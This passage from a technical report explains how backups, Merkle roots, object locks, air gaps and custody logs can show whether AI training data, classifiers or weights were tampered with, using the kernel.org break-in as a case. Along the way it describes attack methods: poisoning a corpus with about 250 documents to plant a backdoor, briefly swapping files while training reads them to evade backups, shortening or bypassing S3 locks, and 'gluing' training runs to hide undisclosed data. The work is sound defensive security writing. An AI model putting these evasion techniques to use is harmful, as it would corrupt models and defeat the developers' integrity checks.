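A root hash kept somewhere safe is enough to show that a corpus has changed. A backup can also show *what* changed, because it contains the old text. If the router page used to warn against sharing the administrator password and no longer does, an investigator with the old copy can read the missing sentence. An investigator with just the hashes would know only that the page had changed.

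A developer can also use a backup to repair poisoned data. *Trainwreck* (2023) describes a way to poison images so that a classifier trained on them performs badly, and its first recommended defence is to keep a second copy of the data. The changes are hard to see in any one image, so the model's owners may blame the poor results on the model's design or the training procedure. With a clean copy, the developer can find the altered images by comparing hashes and restore the originals.

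Backups also help with reproduction. Repeating a training run requires the exact data it used, and by then a working corpus has usually changed. *Your Training Data Is Your Most Valuable IP* (2025), a post by a product marketing manager at the storage company Backblaze, makes this argument and sensibly recommends locking a copy of the dataset before training begins. It also says that this guarantees the ability to reproduce the exact model, which is too strong. The developer would also need the same code and settings, and even then different GPUs can produce different models.

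### What the vendors claim

The same post claims that immutable storage, where data cannot be changed or deleted until a set date, "prevents data poisoning attacks". Frederik Schouboe, a co-founder of the backup company Keepit, makes a broader claim to customers in *Is your data the raw material that will build your competitive advantage?* (2026): "Your backup is that provenance record." Both companies sell the storage they describe.

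Backblaze's claim holds for an intruder who tries to overwrite the locked copy. But the company's description of poisoning also includes biased samples and mislabelled data, which can already be in the data when it arrives. Backblaze advises developers to have their collection software lock each dataset as soon as it is created. This helps an investigator because it leaves less time for anyone to alter the data before it is locked. However, if the router page was malicious when the crawler fetched it, the lock preserves the malicious version.

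Schouboe accurately describes a backup as a record of what the data looked like at one point in time. He also cites IBM's definition of provenance, which covers who created the data and who modified it. A backup contains this information only if somebody recorded it separately and backed up that record too.

*Trainwreck* is more careful, recommending that defenders keep a "guaranteed-clean canonical copy" and compare the working data's hashes against it. With such a copy, the method is reliable because matching hashes show that the working data is clean too, but the comparison can't establish that the copy itself is clean.

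### What has to be true before a match counts

Even to show that data is unaltered, a match with a backup depends on several conditions:

| Condition | How it can fail | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copy predates the tampering | The intruder changed the data on 3 March, and the oldest copy is from 10 March | Separate evidence of when the intruder arrived |
| The backup software read the real, untampered data | Malware gives the backup program the original file and the training job an altered one | A copy made by a separate, trusted machine that reads the disks directly |
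| The copy's date is right | An intruder relabels a June copy as a March one | An outside authority's timestamp on the copy's Merkle root |
| Nobody has changed the copy since | The intruder's stolen account can also write to the backups | A copy of the root that the intruder could not reach |
| Trustworthy software restores and compares the copy | A compromised program reports a match whatever it reads | A restore onto a freshly installed machine |

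The conditions about software reflect a real risk, since some malware already hides files from the people looking for them. *Ebury is alive but unseen* (M.Léveillé, 2024), a white paper from the security company ESET, describes a program that infects Linux servers. When an administrator lists the files from an infected session, the list looks normal but omits the malicious file. An intruder could use the same technique to hide an altered training file from a backup program.

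The timing condition is also awkward to apply, because an investigator has to know when the tampering happened to choose a copy from before it, but is often searching the copies to find that out.

### How much a match should change the odds

A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows what a match can and cannot do. Suppose that, before comparing anything, an investigator thinks there is a 90% chance that the data is clean, a 7% chance that it was already harmful when the developer made the copy, and a 3% chance that somebody altered it maliciously afterwards. Suppose also that the copy meets every condition in the table. The investigator multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a match in that case, then divides by the total, which is 97%:

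| Possibility | Before the comparison | Chance of a match | After a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 90% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Harmful before the copy | 7% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Altered after the copy | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The match rules out alteration after the copy, so the 3% probability assigned to it is divided proportionally between the other two possibilities. The odds of clean data against data that was harmful before the copy stay at 90 to 7, about 13 to 1. Even a hundred matching backups of the same data, from the same day or later, would leave the probability of clean data at 92.8%.

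A match with the backup raises the probability that the data is clean by much more when the investigator has a strong reason to suspect recent tampering. After a break-in by someone who could write to the corpus, the starting probabilities might be 50% that the data is clean, 5% that it was already harmful when the backup was made, and 45% that it has been altered since. A match would rule out the last possibility, which accounts for most of the investigator's suspicion, and raise the probability of clean data from 50% to 91%.

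A match is weaker evidence that the data is clean if the copy might not meet all the conditions. Suppose an intruder who altered the data had a one-in-five chance of also altering the backup. With the original figures, a match would then leave a 0.6% probability that the data was altered after the copy was made, and would raise the probability that the data is clean only to 92.2%.

These starting figures are all invented, and nobody has good real ones. Backblaze cites a survey in which 26% of US and UK organisations said they had been hit by AI data poisoning in the previous year. But organisations can report only the poisoning they know about, and some may be counting ordinary bad data.

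### Which copies carry the change?

Suppose an intruder alters 250 documents in the example corpus on day 0, and somebody discovers the break-in on day 45, just after that night's backup. The developer backs up the corpus every night and keeps the latest 30 copies. One monthly copy, from day −10, also survives.

| Copy | Available on day 45? | Contains the altered documents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
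| Monthly, day −10 | Yes | No |
| Nightly, up to day −1 | No | No |
| Nightly, days 0 to 15 | No | Yes |
| Nightly, days 16 to 45 | Yes | Yes |

The developer could have compared the live corpus with all 30 nightly copies and found no sign of the change. If somebody had discovered the break-in on day 28, the developer would still have had the copy from day −1. The developer's software deleted that copy the next night to make room, and after that only the monthly copy could have revealed the change.

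An investigator can find out when a particular page changed without checking all 31 surviving copies. The router page in the copy from day −10 differs from today's, so the investigator checks the copy halfway along the list, from day 30. It already contains the altered page, so the page must have changed earlier. The investigator then checks the copies from days 22, 18 and 16, which all contain the altered page too. These four checks show that the page changed between day −10 and day 16, and no surviving copy can narrow that range. If the developer had kept every nightly copy since day −10, six checks would have traced the change to a single day.

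This method, called binary search, works only if the altered page stays altered. If an intruder changed the page on day 17, restored it on day 19 and changed it again on day 40, the search would find only the change on day 40. Reading and hashing all 31 copies would also reveal the earlier change, provided one of the copies was made while that change was in place. This would take about 17 hours at 2 gigabytes a second.

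At the start of an investigation, nobody knows which pages to suspect, so the investigator has to compare the whole copy from day −10 with today's corpus. Developers change their data all the time, so there will be many differences. In this example, they might be 1.5 million pages added from a new crawl, 899,750 deletions for opt-outs, and 250 edited pages that match no step in the lineage record. The investigator can pick out the 250 only by using the record to account for the other 2.4 million or so.

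Matching totals don't rule out tampering, because an intruder could have hidden the malicious pages among the 1.5 million new ones and removed the same number of genuine pages. The investigator should compare each new page with the manifest that the developer made on receiving the crawl, and rerun the other recorded steps on the older copy to see whether they produce the same documents. This won't expose a poisoned input to a recorded step, such as the cached list of duplicates described earlier, because the rerun will use the same input and repeat the bad result. An unexplained edit may also be innocent, like the engineer's unlogged repair of broken characters.

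### How long do intruders go unnoticed?

Whether 30 nightly copies are enough depends partly on dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, so in at least half of those cases 30 nightly copies would not have reached back to the intruder's arrival. Attackers using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days.

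The other figures look much better. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) reports a median of three days across 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025. The median was two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored, and five for organisations that called in its incident-response team. But 84% of the cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, and more than two-thirds came from customers Sophos already monitored.

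Someone who poisons training data probably tries to stay hidden longer than a ransomware gang does. The gang has to announce itself to get paid, whereas the poisoner gains nothing until the developer trains on the data, which might be months away. IBM's *Immutable backups* suggests keeping copies long enough to cover known ransomware dwell times. That is reasonable for recovering from ransomware but likely too short for investigating tampering.

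Dwell-time figures also leave out undetected intrusions, and they depend on logs that are often missing. Sophos found that problems with log retention doubled in a year, largely because of firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, or in some cases 24 hours. Kutscher warns that organisations that keep logs for 90 days, as is common, cannot see how a long intrusion began. If the surviving logs start after the intruder arrived, investigators can easily date the arrival too late and trust a copy made after the intrusion began.

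For text, keeping copies longer is fairly cheap. Two years of monthly copies of the example corpus would take up 96 terabytes, and two years of monthly manifests would take up less than one terabyte. The manifests alone would be enough for an investigator who only needs to date a change.

### Swapping the data and putting it back

An intruder can also alter the data so briefly that no backup includes the change. Suppose the nightly backup runs at 2 a.m. At 9 a.m., the intruder replaces one file with a version containing 250 poisoned documents, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor. The training job reads the file at 10 a.m., and the intruder restores the original at 11 a.m. The next backup is identical to the previous one, so comparing backups won't reveal that the model trained on the poisoned documents.

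If the developer made one copy a day at a random time, the copy would have about a one-in-twelve chance of falling within that two-hour window. An intruder who knows the schedule can reduce the chance to zero. If the intruder knows the seed and the order of the data, they can predict when the job will read each file and make the swap even shorter. An intruder with access to the training cluster might instead alter a temporary copy on its disks, which the developer probably doesn't back up.

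Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes it for model files, which an attacker can modify after the processor checks them but before the GPU uses them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) says most datasets can probably be verified once before training, but an attacker could likewise modify the data between that check and training.

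A dishonest trainer can hide the use of undisclosed data without altering the recorded dataset. Choi and colleagues describe "gluing" two training runs together. The trainer submits the early checkpoints from one run and the later ones from another, which may have used undisclosed data before the join. A backup of the declared dataset would still match, because the undisclosed data was never in it. A verifier can detect the gluing by repeating the training across the join, or by testing whether the later checkpoint has memorised the documents that supposedly came before it. Choi and colleagues' tests can miss undeclared data added within a single run, and the backup would not reveal it either.

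Catching a swap requires a record of what entered the model, such as a hash of each batch, logged as the training job reads it. In the example above, some of the documents in the log would not match anything in the manifest. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes using hashes to stop an attacker from claiming that a model was trained on different data. It also warns that being able to verify training is not enough to detect and counter attacks. Somebody would still have to compare the log with a trusted manifest, preferably before using the model.

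### How independent is the copy?

A matching copy is useful evidence only if the intruder, or whatever else changed the original, would probably have left the copy alone. Storage companies often call a backup "independent" when it is on different machines, but it can share other things with the original. One of them is the capture path, the route by which the data reached the copy:

| What is separate | Example | What could still affect both copies |
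| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost nothing | A snapshot on the same storage system | A hardware fault, or anyone who controls the system |
| Hardware | A nightly copy on another server with the same administrators | One stolen administrator password |
| Hardware and administrators | A nightly copy held by an outside company | Any change made before the backup software read the data |
| Hardware, administrators and capture path | An auditor's own download from Common Crawl | A page that was already malicious when Common Crawl copied it |
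| All of these and the source | The manufacturer's own archive of its router manuals | Bad advice from the manufacturer itself |

An outside company's nightly copy can be excellent evidence of what happened to the data after it was copied, but it is no evidence of what the developer's pipeline did before that, because the backup software copied whatever the pipeline had produced.

A backup on separate hardware can be almost worthless as evidence if it shares credentials with the system it backs up. Many companies manage employee accounts through Microsoft's Active Directory, and an administrator there can often log in to the backup system too. Kutscher describes ransomware gangs exploiting badly configured Active Directory services to create administrator accounts, and deleting backups from cloud storage. He recommends separating the backup system from the company's Active Directory. He is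 concerned about recovery, but the advice matters at least as much for evidence, because an intruder who can replace a backup may leave a copy that matches the altered data, which is harder to notice than a missing backup.

Deduplicated storage also makes backup copies less independent. To save space, many backup systems store each distinct block of data once and have every copy refer to it. If 0.1% of the example corpus changes each day, 30 nightly copies would take up only about 4.1 terabytes instead of 120. The 30 copies of the router page would be 30 references to the same few blocks. A system that checks each block against its hash will detect accidental damage, but an intruder who can rewrite both the blocks and the index could change the page in all 30 copies at once, and comparing the copies would not reveal the change.

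### The kernel.org break-in

The 2011 break-in at kernel.org shows independent copies doing what people hope backups will do. The site distributes the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on millions of machines. On 28 August, its administrators discovered an intruder on several servers. eWeek's *Attackers Hit Kernel.org but Linux Kernel Likely Spared* reported that the intruder had apparently used a compromised user credential and gained root access (full control).

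In the Linux Foundation's *The cracking of kernel.org*, the kernel developer Jonathan Corbet explained why he was sure the code was safe. Kernel developers use Git, which names each version with a hash that depends on every file in it and all earlier versions. Thousands of people had complete copies. If the intruder had changed an existing file on kernel.org, Git would have detected a mismatch when those people next updated their copies. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, kept his working copy elsewhere, so if the intruder had added new code on top of the published version, Git would have warned him the next time he tried to make a change.

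This evidence is very strong for code that was already there. The clones were on different hardware, and their many owners had been updating them before and during the break-in. To fake a match, the intruder would have had to alter nearly all of them, as well as Torvalds's copy. The administrators were slightly more cautious than Corbet. Their notice, *Security breach on kernel.org* (2011), said they believed the source code was unaffected and were still verifying this.

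The clones were not fully independent, though. CNCF's *kernel.org Infrastructure Compromise* quotes an email from the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman saying that some developers' own systems had been penetrated. Replying to that email in *kernel.org status*, akwatts (2011) asked whether the intruder could have faked a code submission that a legitimate maintainer then accepted. If so, Git would have hashed the malicious code and distributed it to every clone as part of the official history. The clones would all have matched, just as every backup matches when a malicious page was in the corpus from the start.

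akwatts was also worried about the compressed release files that ordinary users relied on more than Git, and asked someone with clean copies from a source other than kernel.org to publish their checksums. A reader comment on the Linux news site LWN suggested putting a version's Git hash in its release announcement. An intruder would then have to take over the sites that carried the announcement as well as kernel.org.

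In 2024, ESET published evidence that some of the servers had been compromised long before August 2011, the date the administrators' notice had given for the break-in. According to M.Léveillé, the Ebury malware had been on at least four of the servers between 2009 and 2011, and probably on two of them for as long as two years. The attackers held 551 usernames with hashed passwords and had recovered the plaintext passwords for 275. At least one of the four servers appears to have hosted source code.

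Outsiders can't easily check this account. A journalist posting as dangoodin complained in 2024 that the administrators had never published the post-mortem they promised. In the same thread, Konstantin Ryabitsev, who began working on kernel.org after the break-in, said he hadn't heard the two-year figure before and didn't know what ESET had based it on. According to the white paper, ESET drew on servers seized by police, which contained the attackers' records of their activities and victims.

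CNCF considers it unlikely that the compromise involved the source code. Even if ESET is right, the longer intrusion barely weakens the evidence for older code, because anyone with a clone from before 2009 can check that today's history still contains the old one unchanged. For code added during those two years, comparing clones can show that everybody received the same version, but not that it was harmless. Catching harmful code depended on the people who reviewed each change, and a corpus of a billion documents has no comparable reviewers.

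A developer who can't hand out thousands of copies of a private corpus could instead give the corpus's 32-byte Merkle root to several outside parties. Those parties could then expose any later change, but only the developer would have the data needed to repair it.

### Fetching the data again

Investigating what happened before the developer's first copy requires a copy obtained another way, for example by crawling the pages again. A fresh download of the router page could reveal changes made inside the developer's pipeline, by a data vendor, or by an attacker who controlled the site only briefly. Crawling again could also reveal that an attacker edited a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot. But if a page was malicious when the developer first collected it and nobody has corrected it since, the two versions will match.

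Most mismatches will have innocent causes, as they probably did when Carlini and colleagues checked old image hashes against a fresh download. Text pages change too, and someone has to read both versions to decide whether the difference matters.

An outside archive, such as the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, may have a copy from around the same date as the developer's, which avoids many of these innocent differences. Carlini and colleagues similarly allow for a trusted third party to supply a dataset's hashes. But the archive may never have saved a given page, or may have saved it while the attacker controlled it. The investigator also has to put the archived page through the same extraction and editing steps as the corpus, since a corpus page with its footer removed won't match the original HTML.

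Unlike another backup, such an archive can help distinguish clean data from data that was already harmful when it was copied. Suppose comparing the data with the archive exposes 60% of the cases in which the data was already harmful, and never raises a false alarm. If the data matches both the backup and the archive, the 7% in the earlier calculation falls to 2.8%, and the probability that the data is clean rises from 92.8% to 97.0%. False alarms would make a real comparison less informative, and nobody could read all the mismatches in a billion documents. The method is more practical for a short list of suspicious pages, such as those from domains that changed owners shortly before the crawl.

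## What do immutable and air-gapped storage add, and how do they fail?

A match with a backup is poor evidence if an intruder could have edited the backup too. Immutable storage guards against this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. Air-gapped storage does so by having no network connection to the working systems, except during short transfers in some setups. Companies mostly buy either kind to recover from ransomware, but both also make a backup better evidence.

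### Write-once media and object locks

The simplest immutable storage is a disc or tape that a drive can write only once. On a recordable optical disc, a laser makes marks that no drive can erase. Write-once tape has an ordinary magnetic coating, so its protection comes from the drive, which detects that the cartridge is write-once and won't record over it. Anyone who can pick up the disc or tape can still destroy it, or replace it with another that has the same label.

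Cloud providers enforce a similar rule in software. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a feature called Object Lock in S3, a storage service that treats each file as an object. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for locks that end on a set date, and a legal hold, which has no end date:

| Lock | Who can remove it early | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission | On the set date |
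| Compliance mode | Nobody, including the account's root user | On the set date, which users can postpone but not bring forward |
| Legal hold | Anyone with permission to manage holds | When somebody removes it |

In governance mode, a request to delete a locked object must include an extra line asking to bypass the lock. The AWS web console adds this line by default, so an administrator with the bypass permission can delete the object there by accident. An intruder using that administrator's login can delete it too.

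An attacker may not need long to get such a login in a company that manages its cloud accounts through Active Directory. According to MEA Tech Watch's *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), attackers took 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server once inside an organisation. AWS suggests testing settings in governance mode before switching to compliance mode, which is the only mode strong enough to protect evidence from a rogue administrator.

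Even a compliance lock protects only one version of an object, not its name. If the developer of the example corpus locks a file called web-0412, an intruder can still upload a poisoned file under that name. S3 keeps the locked original but makes the upload the current version, so a training job that loads web-0412 by name gets the poisoned file. An ordinary delete request also appears to succeed, because S3 hides the original behind a marker. An investigator can recover the original in both cases, but a model may already have trained on the poisoned file. The training job should therefore request the exact version by its ID and check its hash.

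An intruder can also weaken the locks on future copies. A developer can set a default lock for everything in a bucket (an S3 storage container), but an individual upload's settings override it. If the backup job's account has permission to set locks, an intruder who controls that account can lock each new copy for one day, AWS's minimum, instead of the intended two years. A bucket policy that sets a longer minimum would prevent this.

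### How a lock can fail

A lock that ends on a date depends on the storage system's clock. Suppose a developer runs its own storage and locks a copy on 1 March until 28 August. In April, an intruder with administrator access moves the clock forward to September, deletes the copy and moves the clock back. A well-designed system prevents administrators from doing this, and customers of a cloud service can't change its clock. But many machines set their clocks from a time server on the network, and an intruder could attack that server instead.

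*Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026) recommends at least three time sources in different places, with authentication and urgent alerts for anomalies. The purpose is to keep log timestamps accurate, but the same precautions would make it harder to end a lock early.

An intruder can make an encrypted backup unreadable by deleting its key, even if the storage lock keeps every byte intact. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests keeping a printed copy of the master key in a safe. If the developer computed the Merkle root before encrypting the data, an investigator can still use it to check the live corpus after the key is lost.

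The only way to delete a compliance-mode object early on AWS is to delete the whole account. An intruder with enough control of the account could do that, or delete the logins that staff use to reach the backup. NCSC advises customers to agree with the provider beforehand on another way to get access, such as a passphrase that the customer keeps on paper and gives by phone. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend keeping copies meant for recovery from an attack in a separate cloud account, so that losing the working account doesn't affect them.

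Locks also don't protect against someone who controls the storage software or the computer it runs on. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that compromised storage software can give users incorrect data even when the stored data is intact, and can falsely report that snapshots exist or that security settings are on. A backup system may run as a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose disk is a file on a real one. Whoever controls the real computer can edit that file without going through the lock. Google Cloud reports that attackers targeted virtualisation infrastructure in about 43% of the ransomware intrusions its responders handled in 2025, up from 29% in 2024. An investigator therefore needs to read the disks on a separate, trusted machine and check the data against a root kept elsewhere.

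The most ordinary failure is that the lock expires before anyone discovers the intrusion. A 90-day lock would have expired before discovery in at least half of the espionage cases behind the 122-day median given earlier. If nobody knows in advance how long a copy will matter, the developer can turn on an AWS "event hold" with a duration of, say, one year. The copy then stays locked until a year after somebody releases the hold, even if an intruder releases it.

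Keeping a fixed number of copies creates a similar weakness. The developer in the earlier example kept the latest 30 nightly backups. An intruder who could start backups could make 30 in one night and replace every copy from before the break-in. NCSC therefore recommends keeping copies for a fixed period. It also recommends alerts for mass deletions, stopped backups and changes to retention settings, sent by a route that still works if the customer's systems are compromised.

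### Three kinds of air gap

Owl Cyber Defense's *Comments on the Upcoming NIST Special Publication 1800-25A* argues that attackers can't damage offline copies, such as tapes on a shelf, without physical access to them. The company sells equipment for isolated networks, but the argument is sound for copies that are already on the shelf.

Other vaults connect to the working systems for each transfer and then disconnect. Chandramouli and Hibbard treat this as a less strict form of air gap and advise weighing it against the value of the data and the skill of the likely attacker. A full copy of the 4-terabyte example corpus takes about 53 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, so a vault that takes one every night is connected for 3.7% of the time. That percentage understates the risk, because an intruder already on the backup server can wait for the connection to open.

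A one-way link, or data diode, lets data into the vault but not out. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a detector, so no signal can travel back. An intruder can still send the vault a file designed to exploit a bug in its software, but can't log in or see the result. The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived, so the vault has to check the hashes itself, and a person has to go there to read the outcome.

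Chandramouli and Hibbard list further precautions for strict air gaps, including measures against signals carried by sound, light or heat. Such signals are mainly useful for stealing secrets. An intruder could use them to alter a copy only if malicious software were already running inside the vault.

### What crosses the gap

Poisoned data crosses any of these gaps with the next scheduled copy. If an intruder edits the router page on Tuesday afternoon and the vault opens at 2 a.m. on Wednesday, the vault receives the edited page and protects it like any other. Older copies in the vault are safe, but each new copy includes any tampering present in the working data at the time of the transfer.

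Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a related attack, which they also call poisoning. An attacker who can't damage the existing backups interferes with the backup process, waits until the good copies are too old to be useful, and then attacks the original data. A six-month-old copy is nearly worthless to a company that needs last night's sales records, but it may be the best copy available to an investigator looking for changes to a training corpus.

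They recommend scanning copies with anti-malware tools and recording the results in a catalogue. A scan could find an infected program among the stored files, but not a router page that tells readers to share their administrator password, because that page contains no malware.

For text, it is more useful to have a machine inside the vault check each new version of the corpus against the previous version and the lineage record, as in the earlier search for unexplained edits. An intruder on the working network could falsify the lineage record but couldn't tamper with the comparison.

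### A custody log for the tapes

Removable media need their own chain of custody, because a tape can change hands many times without leaving any trace on a computer. For sensitive data, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend an inventory of each item's location, owner and contents, and suggest considering tracking tags and tamper protection. An invented log for one tape might read:

| Time | Event | Person | Seal number |
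| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March, 16:10 | Took tape from drive and sealed the case | R. Osei | 50217 |
| 3 March, 17:00 | Collected case for delivery | Courier | 50217 |
| 4 March, 10:20 | Received case at vault | J. Hale | 50391 |

The seal changed during the 17 hours that the courier had the tape, so somebody opened the case. If the developer gave the Merkle root to an auditor before the tape left the building, the auditor can check the tape's contents against it. A match would show that the corpus is unaltered, although somebody may have copied it. If the contents don't match, or the case is empty, the root doesn't show who was responsible, but the log narrows the search to that one journey.

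When they work, an immutable lock and an air gap both support the claim that what an investigator reads now is what the developer wrote on a given date. Neither shows that what the developer wrote was accurate. The date comes from the storage system's clock or the custody log, unless the developer also got a trusted timestamp.

### How often do attackers reach backups?

Most of the evidence is about ransomware attacks and comes from companies that sell security services. Kutscher describes a "systemic shift" in 2025, in which ransomware groups attacked backup systems, identity services and the software that manages virtual machines. Ransomware made up 13% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's clients are organisations that called for help, so its cases don't show how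 common these attacks are among organisations overall.

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports a company-commissioned survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, and 66% of those victims used backups to recover, up from 54% a year earlier. The survey doesn't give the share whose backups were attacked, but if the answers are accurate, attackers left no usable backup in at most about 34% of encryption cases. The true figure is probably lower, since some victims may never have had a backup. Victims could give more than one answer, and 48% said they got data back by paying, so at least 14% did both. This suggests that some backups were incomplete or slow to restore.

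These figures are of little use for judging the threat from someone who poisons training data. Such an attacker would rather the backups stay in place and contain the same alteration as the live data, and a survey can't include altered backups that nobody has detected.

### What the official guidance recommends

NIST (2020) published the original storage guidelines, Special Publication 800-209. The version by Chandramouli and Hibbard is a draft revision that was open for public comment until 8 September 2026 and may still change. The draft and the NCSC principles are mainly about restoring systems. CISA's basic advice to keep backups offline and encrypted, and to test them regularly, has the same purpose.

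The NIST draft recommends removing obsolete snapshots and replicas because every extra copy is another chance for data to leak, but an investigator may need the oldest copy available. The draft's advice on copies kept specifically to protect against attacks suits training data well. It recommends keeping these copies much longer, partly to allow for investigations and partly because some attacks stay dormant for a long time. It also calls for regular full copies that don't depend on the working data, immutable storage at another site, and access for only a few senior people with separate logins.

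NCSC suggests that the backup service refuse all destructive requests from customer accounts, including administrators' accounts, unless the customer confirms them through a separate channel. An intruder would then have to compromise both the account and the channel. This also protects against a single rogue insider, unless that insider is trusted to give the confirmation.

### A vault for the example corpus

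The developer of the example corpus needs both full copies and roots in its vault, because a root can reveal a change but only a full copy can restore the original data. Each version needs its own full copy, which takes 53 minutes to transfer and 4 terabytes to store. The manifest takes about 26 seconds to transfer. The root is only 32 bytes, or 64 characters on paper, so the developer can easily keep it in several places.

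The vault should compute the root itself as the data arrives. Hashing at 2 gigabytes a second, the speed used earlier, is faster than the link, so this adds almost no time. If the result differs from the root that the developer's pipeline signed, the data changed on the way. The developer can give the root to an auditor, put a printed copy in a safe and store another under a compliance lock in a separate cloud account, so that an intruder would have to replace every copy to hide a change.

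The NIST draft says that backups should cover everything needed to rebuild a system, including software images, certificates, encryption keys, access lists and configuration files. For a training project, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Asset | When to copy it | What goes into the vault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw crawl | On arrival, before any processing | Full copy, manifest and root |
| Training corpus | Whenever the developer fixes a version for training | Full copy, manifest and root |
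| Lineage records and attestations | After each processing step | Full copy |
| Code, configuration, quality classifiers and cached lists | At the start of each job that uses them | Full copy and hashes |
| Checkpoints | As training saves them | Hash of every one; full copy of one a day and of the final weights |
| Batch hashes and access logs | Continuously | Full copy |
| Encryption keys | Whenever they change | Paper copy in a different safe |

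Because checkpoints are so large, a developer can compromise by storing the hash of each one in the vault and keeping most of the full copies on ordinary storage, where changes to them can still be detected. For a model with 7 billion weights, one checkpoint with its optimiser state takes up roughly 100 gigabytes. At Open-1B's rate of one every 100 steps, a run of about 81,000 steps would produce 810 checkpoints, or 81 terabytes, about 20 times the size of the corpus.

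Monthly or even nightly transfers are too infrequent for logs, since an intruder may edit them within minutes and some firewalls keep them for only a day. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend sending log entries to central servers as events happen, keeping at least one copy off-site and protecting the stored logs from changes. A continuous stream suits a one-way link but not a vault that is usually disconnected, so the developer could use a one-way link for the logs and batch hashes, and tapes or scheduled transfers for the corpus.

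The developer also has to test that the copies can be restored. The NIST draft recommends testing backups of critical data at least monthly, and restoring copies to an isolated machine instead of directly to the working systems. During each test, the developer can also recompute the root to check the evidence.

Finally, the developer has to choose how long each lock lasts. A compliance lock on the text prevents the developer from removing a page before the lock ends, even if the site's owner or a court demands it. The manifest contains only hashes, so the developer can lock it for much longer. For example, the developer might lock the text for two years and the manifest for ten. After the text is deleted, the manifest can still show whether a surviving document is the version that was in the corpus.

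## After an incident, how is it shown that AI assets were not tampered with?

After a break-in, customers want to know whether the intruder changed the training data, the weights or the code. If the developer kept copies and Merkle roots in a vault, comparing hashes takes minutes or hours. Most of the work goes into choosing which copy to compare against and explaining the differences.

### Working through an investigation

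Suppose the developer of the example corpus learns on 20 June that an outsider has been using an engineer's access key. The investigators first preserve the evidence by copying the memory of running machines before anyone switches them off, exporting the access logs and suspending the automatic deletion of old backups. They must also copy the affected servers before anyone repairs them, because reinstalling a server destroys the evidence on it. They can disconnect the servers in the meantime.

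They then work out how early the intruder could have got in. The first suspicious login is on 2 June, but the logs go back only 30 days, to 21 May. The engineer discovers that she accidentally published the key in a code example on 20 April. Anyone could have used it from that day, so the investigators have to treat every change since then as doubtful. If they had relied on the date of the first suspicious login, they might have trusted a copy from 1 May.

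For each asset, the investigators list every identity that could write to it. This includes automated jobs, suppliers, and administrators who could have given themselves permission. They mark the identities that the intruder held, then look for a reference copy that dates from before 20 April and that none of the marked identities could reach:

| Asset | Who could write to it | Did the intruder hold one of these identities? | Reference |
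| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training corpus | 40 engineers, processing jobs, storage administrators | Yes, the engineer's key | Vault copy of 1 April, with its root at an auditor |
| Quality classifier | 3 engineers, one training job | Yes, the same key | Hash in the vault, 1 April |
| Released weights | Release job, 2 administrators | None found | Signed and timestamped hash, 12 March |
| Access logs | Logging service, 2 administrators | None found | Copy sent over a one-way link |

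The investigators found no evidence of tampering, but the logs for the first month are missing, so tampering during that month could have gone undetected. They should therefore check the weights too, which takes under a minute.

Documents in the corpus that match the 1 April copy have not changed since then. For pages collected later, the investigators rely on the manifest made when the pages arrived and on fresh downloads of any suspicious pages.

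Each difference needs an explanation from a record that the intruder could not have written. Suppose the quality classifier's hash changed on 6 June, and the Git commit for the change is under the name of the engineer whose key leaked. The intruder could have made that commit, so the engineer has to confirm that it was hers, and a colleague has to review it. If she can't remember, the investigators can retrain the classifier from code they have reviewed and see whether the result matches.

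If the intruder did replace the classifier, the damage extends to every corpus version the developer filtered with it after 6 June. Those versions still match their own manifests, so the investigators use the lineage record to find them, and then the models trained on them.

Finally, they write down what they couldn't check. Here, that would include the missing logs from 20 April to 21 May, and any page new since 1 April that had disappeared from the web by the time they tried to download it again. Without this list, a reader can't tell an asset that passed a check from one that nobody examined.

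### Custody rules and the courts

If the case might end in court or in someone being fired, the investigators also have to account for how they handled the evidence. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Special Publication 800-86, 2006) divides the work into collection, examination, analysis and reporting. Investigators should choose what to collect first based on its likely value, how soon it will disappear and how much effort it takes to collect. They hash the original and the copy to confirm that they match, lock the original away and work only on copies.

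The NIST guide distinguishes an ordinary backup from a bit-stream image, which copies every bit on a disk. An ordinary backup contains the files but not the remains of deleted ones, so it would omit a poisoned file that an intruder had deleted after training. The guide recommends an image for evidence that might be needed in a prosecution. Investigators normally connect the disk through a write blocker when making the image, which prevents their computer from changing the disk.

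Under ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), an international standard for collecting and preserving digital evidence, a custody record should give each item's identifier, who accessed it, when and where, who took it out of storage and why, and any unavoidable change, with the name of the person responsible. Investigators should also document their methods well enough for someone else to assess or repeat them. They may make a partial copy when a full one is impractical, if they justify the choice. Being able to use a partial copy matters for training data because nobody can remove the disks from a cloud provider's data centre, and a customer can usually copy only the files.

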